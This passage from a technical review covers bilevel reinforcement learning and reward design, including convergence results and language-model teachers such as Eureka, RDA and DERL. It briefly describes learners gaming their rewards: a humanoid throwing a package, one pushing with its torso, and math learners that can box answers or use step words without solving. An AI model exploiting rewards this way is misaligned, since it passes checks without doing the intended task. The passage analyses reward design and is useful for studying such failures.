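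### What the 2026 theorems guarantee

The table ignores logarithmic factors. The rates are only roughly comparable, because the problems and measures of accuracy differ.

| Result | Main assumptions | Samples needed | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, τ shrinking to zero | Finitely many states and actions, an invertible Hessian, and a gradient condition on the learner | 1/ε¹⁰ | The best x found so far approaches a stationary point of the original problem |
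| Zeng and colleagues, fixed τ | The same | 1/ε³ | The same, for the regularised problem |
| Saxena and colleagues | A policy network that can nearly represent the Boltzmann policy | 1/ε² | x approaches a stationary point, up to an error from the network's limits |
| Gaur and colleagues | Finitely many actions, specified network designs, and a strong penalty for leaving a reference policy | 1/ε² | x approaches a stationary point for a learner that stays near the reference policy |
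| Saxena and Aggarwal | A constraint that some policy meets with room to spare, and a simulator that can return to earlier states | 1/ε⁸, with equal accuracy for teacher and learner | x approaches a stationary point, and the learner nearly meets its constraint and maximises its reward |

At a rate of 1/ε², making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of samples by 100. At 1/ε¹⁰, it multiplies the number by ten billion. Only the slowest rate applies to the original problem, without permanent regularisation or a constraint. Zeng and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first with such a proof. But the bound covers the best of the values of x so far, without identifying which one that is.

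A stationary point is a value of x where the hypergradient is zero, and it need not be a good choice. In the phone example, the hypergradient is zero at a cut of about 0.05, which gives the lowest score of any cut between 0 and 0.8. Gradient ascent would normally move away from that point, but it might reduce the cut to zero and stay there.

Zeng and colleagues' gradient condition is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires the learner's gradient to be large whenever its policy is far from optimal, so the learner cannot get stuck. Gaur and colleagues give an example in which the learner can get stuck at a poor policy even though the policy is smooth and tries every action, and the learner's value estimates can be exact. Theorems that assume the condition therefore do not cover every neural network.

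Gaur and colleagues instead prove what they need for their own network design. If the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is strong enough, the learner has a single best response near that policy, and with high probability training stays in that region. The guarantee therefore covers only the best policy within the region, and a better one may exist outside it.

All these algorithms also run the learner's training. A base station cannot train a second version of phone 1 whose objective gives slight weight to the network's goal, unless it builds a simulated phone and has access to the real phone's objective.

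### When the teacher does not know the learner's reward

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) presented a method for a teacher that sees only the learner's behaviour. Like the teacher Rabinovich and colleagues studied, this one changes how the environment responds to actions. It does not change the rewards. To predict the learner's response, the teacher first estimates the learner's reward from the learner's behaviour, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning.

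Behaviour does not reveal the reward completely, because adding a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The estimated reward may therefore contain an arbitrary bonus of this kind, which does no harm until the teacher changes the environment.

Suppose opening a door always leads to room 1 and γ is 0.9. The estimate contains a leftover potential of 3 for room 1 and 0 everywhere else. This potential adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the estimated reward for opening the door and lowers the estimated value of room 1 by 3, which is 2.7 after discounting. The errors cancel, so the teacher predicts the learner's behaviour correctly. If the teacher makes the door lead to room 2, the extra 2.7 remains but nothing cancels it. The teacher then overestimates the learner's value for opening the door, and its hypergradient is wrong.

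Kusaka and colleagues combine estimates from different versions of the environment, because a leftover potential that is consistent with the learner's behaviour in one version will generally conflict with its behaviour in another. They prove that combining the estimates recovers the true reward up to a constant if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the environments differ enough. The constant is harmless because it raises the value of every state equally. The teacher changes the environment at each update anyway, so it gets the variety it needs.

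(A teacher that changes only rewards does not have this problem. If the environment's responses stay the same, the leftover potential cancels whatever bonus the teacher adds.)

Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated building with eight temperature zones, where the teacher set the insulation and airflow and the learner controlled the heating and cooling. The full method kept gradients around 10, while a version that estimated the reward only once produced gradients around 10⁷ and ended with a much worse result. The full method also outperformed a teacher that knew the true reward, whose gradients reached about 1,000. They attribute this advantage to the smoother estimated reward, which happened to steer the teacher away from a poor local optimum.

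The theory assumes that the learner responds optimally to every change. The teacher also needs a simulator or a model of the environment to work out what a learner with the estimated reward would do.

### Searching without gradients

A teacher can also try many reward functions and keep those that work. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, aiming to help a simulated robot cope with changes in its mass, gravity or floor friction. The robot trains only in the standard environment. The teacher can test it in 25 altered environments but receives only its score there.

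The bonus is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings and actions. In each generation, the teacher draws 60 sets of weights, trains a policy with each for 81,920 steps, and ranks the policies by their test scores. It then draws the next 60 sets near the more successful ones, and every new policy starts from the previous generation's best policy.

The next table shows average scores over five runs in 100 further environments. In domain randomisation, the robot trains directly in the altered environments, which requires full access to them.

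| Task | Ordinary PPO | Domain randomisation | Evolved rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The evolved rewards had a higher average than ordinary PPO on every task, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lowest p-value was 0.0079, above the threshold of 0.00625. With five runs per method, an exact version of this test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0079, so a difference would not have been significant even if every run of one method had beaten every run of the other.

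The reward may not have caused the improvement either. The teacher trained up to 6,000 policies and repeatedly kept the best one, which could raise the score even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. A full search takes about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for the PPO baseline and 50 million for domain randomisation.

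### The final policy and the whole training run

The bilevel problem scores the teacher only on what happens under the final policy, whereas the teaching MDP of Yang and colleagues adds up the system-level reward and the teaching cost from the learner's first step.

Suppose the base station can lower A's mean reward for phone 1 by 0.4 or by 0.8. Both cuts make B the better channel. Without entropy regularisation, the phone's final policy uses only B in either case, so the base station no longer has to adjust anything and its bilevel score is 0.70. But if the phone learns with UCB1, the upper bound on its picks of A over 10,000 rounds is 7,370 with the smaller cut and 299 with the larger one. The teaching MDP includes the losses and adjustments from all those rounds. BARFI's penalty on the discount factor favours faster learning only indirectly.

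The bilevel teacher also chooses a fixed rule, so it cannot concentrate its adjustments in the first few rounds, as MERMAIDE does, or respond to what the learner has already experienced. In theory, the learner's response depends only on x, but a phone that has already received many high rewards from channel A may take thousands of rounds to reach that response.

Leaving out the learner's history also makes the proofs manageable. The teaching MDP has an enormous number of possible histories, whereas a bilevel teacher may have only a few numbers to choose. However, the bilevel teacher has to observe or simulate the learner's response to many values of x before it finds a good one. The sample bounds count those steps but not the losses during them. For example, if the base station searched with real phones, it would still lose 0.25 each time one of them used channel A.

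## 2025 and 2026: language models that learn to write rewards

The evolutionary search of Usaratniwart and colleagues could change the weights in a reward formula but not the formula itself. A language model can write the whole formula as code. In the first such systems, the model revised its code based on how learners behaved, but the model itself was not trained. Since December 2025, researchers have also trained the model on the results of its teaching.

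### Eureka: a fixed model that rewrites its code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 as the teacher of simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task in English and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. Each round then had four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A separate learner trains under each one.
3. The system scores each trained learner on the task itself, for example by how often it succeeds.
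4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions, for a total of 400 training runs per task. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Two rounds of 16 reward functions worked better than 32 first attempts, so using feedback helped more than making extra guesses.

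GPT-4, the teacher here, does not know the best behaviour in advance, but its parameters never change, so the next search starts with the same model. What it learns about a task is kept only in its prompt.

### The Reward Design Agent: feedback from video

A task score does not show how the learner succeeded. In one test, a humanoid robot was supposed to stay in contact with a package while pushing it to a target, but under Eureka's reward it threw the package. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues therefore built RDA, which gives the teacher pictures of what the learner did (*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Reinforcement Learning Conference, August 2026).

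RDA's teacher is GPT-5, which splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a part for each subtask. After the learners have trained, GPT-5 uses images from three of each learner's attempts to score every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. It then revises the subtasks and the code of the best reward function.

In the package task, one learner pushed the box with its torso. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so leaning on the box then earned very little.

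Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four humanoid tasks. They measured success with the benchmark's own test, and alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the learner matched the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka, also with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
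| Detailed human reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The humanoid alignment scores need some caution because RDA received a perfect 1.00 on the basketball task although its learners never scored a basket. Without that task, RDA's average alignment score falls to 0.60, compared with 0.46 for Eureka.

RDA's teacher, GPT-5, does not learn either, because the method never updates it. A search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

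### Fixed teachers on equal budgets

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compared six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, giving each the same amount of learner training. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest. Only four of the 30 design choices clearly helped, and most of those were simple, such as summarising the feedback. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

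The comparison also supports doubts about judging from video. Two of the researchers rated whether learners had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 on humanoid tasks. High scores did not guarantee sensible behaviour either. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons.

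Other systems change how the model searches for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a tree search, and *R^2E* (2026) gives the model several specialised roles that work in parallel.

### DERL: training the teacher

In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (DERL), Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train the teacher as well as the learner. They posted the work in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026, when they changed what DERL stands for to Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning. The teacher is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the learner is one with 1.5 or 3 billion.

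For this teacher, one action is a complete reward formula, and the environment's response is the learner's whole training run. The outer loop works as follows:

1. The teacher writes eight formulas.
2. Eight copies of the learner train, each with its own formula.
3. Each trained learner takes a validation test, which gives its formula a score.
4. The teacher updates its parameters to make the formulas with above-average scores more likely.

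The inner loop is the learner's training in step 2. The learner makes several attempts at a task, the formula gives each attempt a reward, and the update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Both loops use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

### The building blocks of a reward

The teacher does not write arbitrary code. It combines a few ready-made measurements with numbers and arithmetic. For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, there are four:

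- g₁ is 1 if the learner completes the task and 0 otherwise.
- g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average step-by-step rewards in the first, middle and last third of the attempt.

Suppose a successful attempt has six steps with rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0. One formula that the teacher wrote for ALFWorld gives

g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3 = 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25

If the step rewards lie between 0 and 1, a failed attempt earns at most 0.5 under this formula and a successful one earns at least 0.67, so success always earns more. The teacher later replaced the multiplication with addition, which removed this guarantee because a failed attempt could then earn 1.5. That version still received one of the highest validation scores.

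The extra measurements help most when every attempt at a task fails. A reward for success alone then gives every attempt 0, so the learner has nothing to compare. Even a tiny bonus for early progress separates the attempts, and GRPO scales up the difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### An update that needs only final scores

If formula i receives validation score vᵢ, its weight in the teacher's update is

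weight = (vᵢ − average score of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

Leaving out some details that limit the size of the step, the teacher then moves its parameters in the direction

average over the eight formulas of [weight × gradient of ln(probability of writing that formula)]

The probability depends only on the teacher's own parameters, so the teacher can treat the learner's training as a black box, whereas the hypergradient methods need its derivative. "Differentiable" in the original title refers to the teacher's update, which Eureka and RDA do not perform.

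In the first of four rounds on ALFWorld, four of the teacher's eight formulas scored between 0.85 and 0.89 and the other four scored almost nothing. The two groups' weights were therefore close to +1 and −1 respectively. By the fourth round, all eight formulas scored above 0.8. Some early formulas failed only because they had an extra closing bracket, which earns an automatic 0, so part of what the teacher learned was to write valid formulas.

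The best score rose only from 0.895 in the first round to 0.898 in the fourth. This difference is within the noise, because a formula that the teacher wrote more than once scored 0.885, 0.875 and 0.879. On this evidence, a teacher that never learned could have done about as well on the validation test by keeping the best of its first eight formulas. The best formulas from the two rounds might still differ on unfamiliar tasks. The validation scores do not seem to reflect performance on such tasks, since they were close to 0.9 while the final learner succeeded on only 65% of unfamiliar tasks.

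### Two versions and their results

In standard DERL, every training run starts from the same base learner. After the search, a new learner trains from scratch with the best formula. In the population version, DERL-pop, the best of the eight learners becomes the starting point for the next round, so the formula can change as the learner improves.

The table gives success rates in per cent. Unfamiliar tasks are of types that were absent from training.

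| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four measurements | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR, the best earlier method | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL-pop | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

On ALFWorld, DERL's advantage is largest on unfamiliar tasks. Averaging the measurements added 11.5 points on familiar tasks but less than one point on unfamiliar ones, so how the formula combines them seems to matter.

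### From 47.7% to 98.2%

DERL-pop's result on familiar ScienceWorld tasks is more than twice that of standard DERL. Longer training does not explain the difference, because the final DERL learner trained for 100 steps and the DERL-pop learner trained for three rounds of 33 steps.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the jump to the changing reward, which they compare to a curriculum. DERL-pop performed about as well as the averaged reward in its first round, better in the second and much better in the third. But between rounds, the teacher writes new formulas and the system also discards seven of the eight learners. The averaged-reward learner trained in a single run without selection, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new formulas from the effect of selection.

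Much of the gain may well come from keeping the best of eight learners after each round. The teacher had made only two updates before the last round, based on 16 scores in total. A test with the same selection but a fixed reward would show how much the new formulas contribute. The improvement barely carried over to unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, where success rose only from 30.1% to 31.3%.

### Mathematics, where some building blocks do harm

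For mathematics problems, the four measurements are whether the final answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains words such as "first" or "step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. A learner can box an answer and use these words without solving the problem.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a learner trained on the plain outcome reward answered 59.1% correctly. Averaging all four measurements lowered this to 54.9%. DERL reached 60.5% and DERL-pop 60.9%, so the teacher avoided the harm from the poor measurements and improved slightly on the plain outcome reward.

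The gain over the plain reward is small. If the test used all 5,000 standard MATH test problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. A much simpler method also did better in a preliminary experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues fitted a formula with 12 adjustable weights to imitate the plain outcome reward. A learner trained with this formula scored 62.9%, compared with 58.8% for the plain reward in the same setting, and finding the formula required no outer loop.

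### The price in training runs

Standard DERL needs a complete training run for every formula it tries. With eight formulas per round, that is about 80 runs for ALFWorld, 40 for ScienceWorld and 64 for mathematics. DERL-pop divides the length of one normal run among its rounds, so it takes about as much training as eight full runs.

| Learner training during the search, in epochs | DERL | DERL-pop |
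|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 10 rounds × 8 × 40 = 3,200 | 10 rounds × 8 × 10 = 800 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 rounds × 8 × 80 = 3,200 | 3 rounds × 8 × 33 = 792 |
| Mathematics | 8 rounds × 8 × 10 = 640 | 7 rounds × 8 × 2 = 112 |

DERL also has to train its final learner. For the mathematics tasks, Cheng and colleagues stopped any run after 3.5 hours, so the 64 runs would take at most 224 hours one after another, or 28 hours if eight ran at once. Updating the teacher takes only minutes.

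The baselines in the results table each trained one learner with one reward, so even DERL-pop used about eight times as much learner training as they did. The comparison shows what results the extra computation can produce, but not whether training the teacher is the best use of it.

The only resource DERL takes into account is computation. It does not penalise the teacher for giving large rewards, which makes sense when the learner is the researchers' own program. If a base station had to pay for every adjustment, the validation score would need to include a penalty for those payments.

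### A bandit with formulas as arms

The teacher in standard DERL always receives the same instruction and always starts with the same base learner, so it faces a bandit problem. Each possible formula is an arm, and the validation score is a noisy reward for picking it. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the teacher relies on similar formulas having similar scores.

Cheng and colleagues measure final performance. They do not prove that the teacher converges, that it finds the best formula, or that its formulas preserve the task's best policies. The convergence proofs for bilevel methods do not apply here, because they concern rewards that vary smoothly with a set of parameters, whereas changing one symbol in a formula can turn a good reward into a useless one.

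DERL-pop is further from any guarantee. Its learner improves from round to round, so the score of a given formula changes too. Unlike a teacher in Yang and colleagues' teaching MDP, DERL-pop's teacher receives only the fixed instruction, not the learner's history. It can adapt to the learner's progress only by changing its parameters, one round after the scores arrive.
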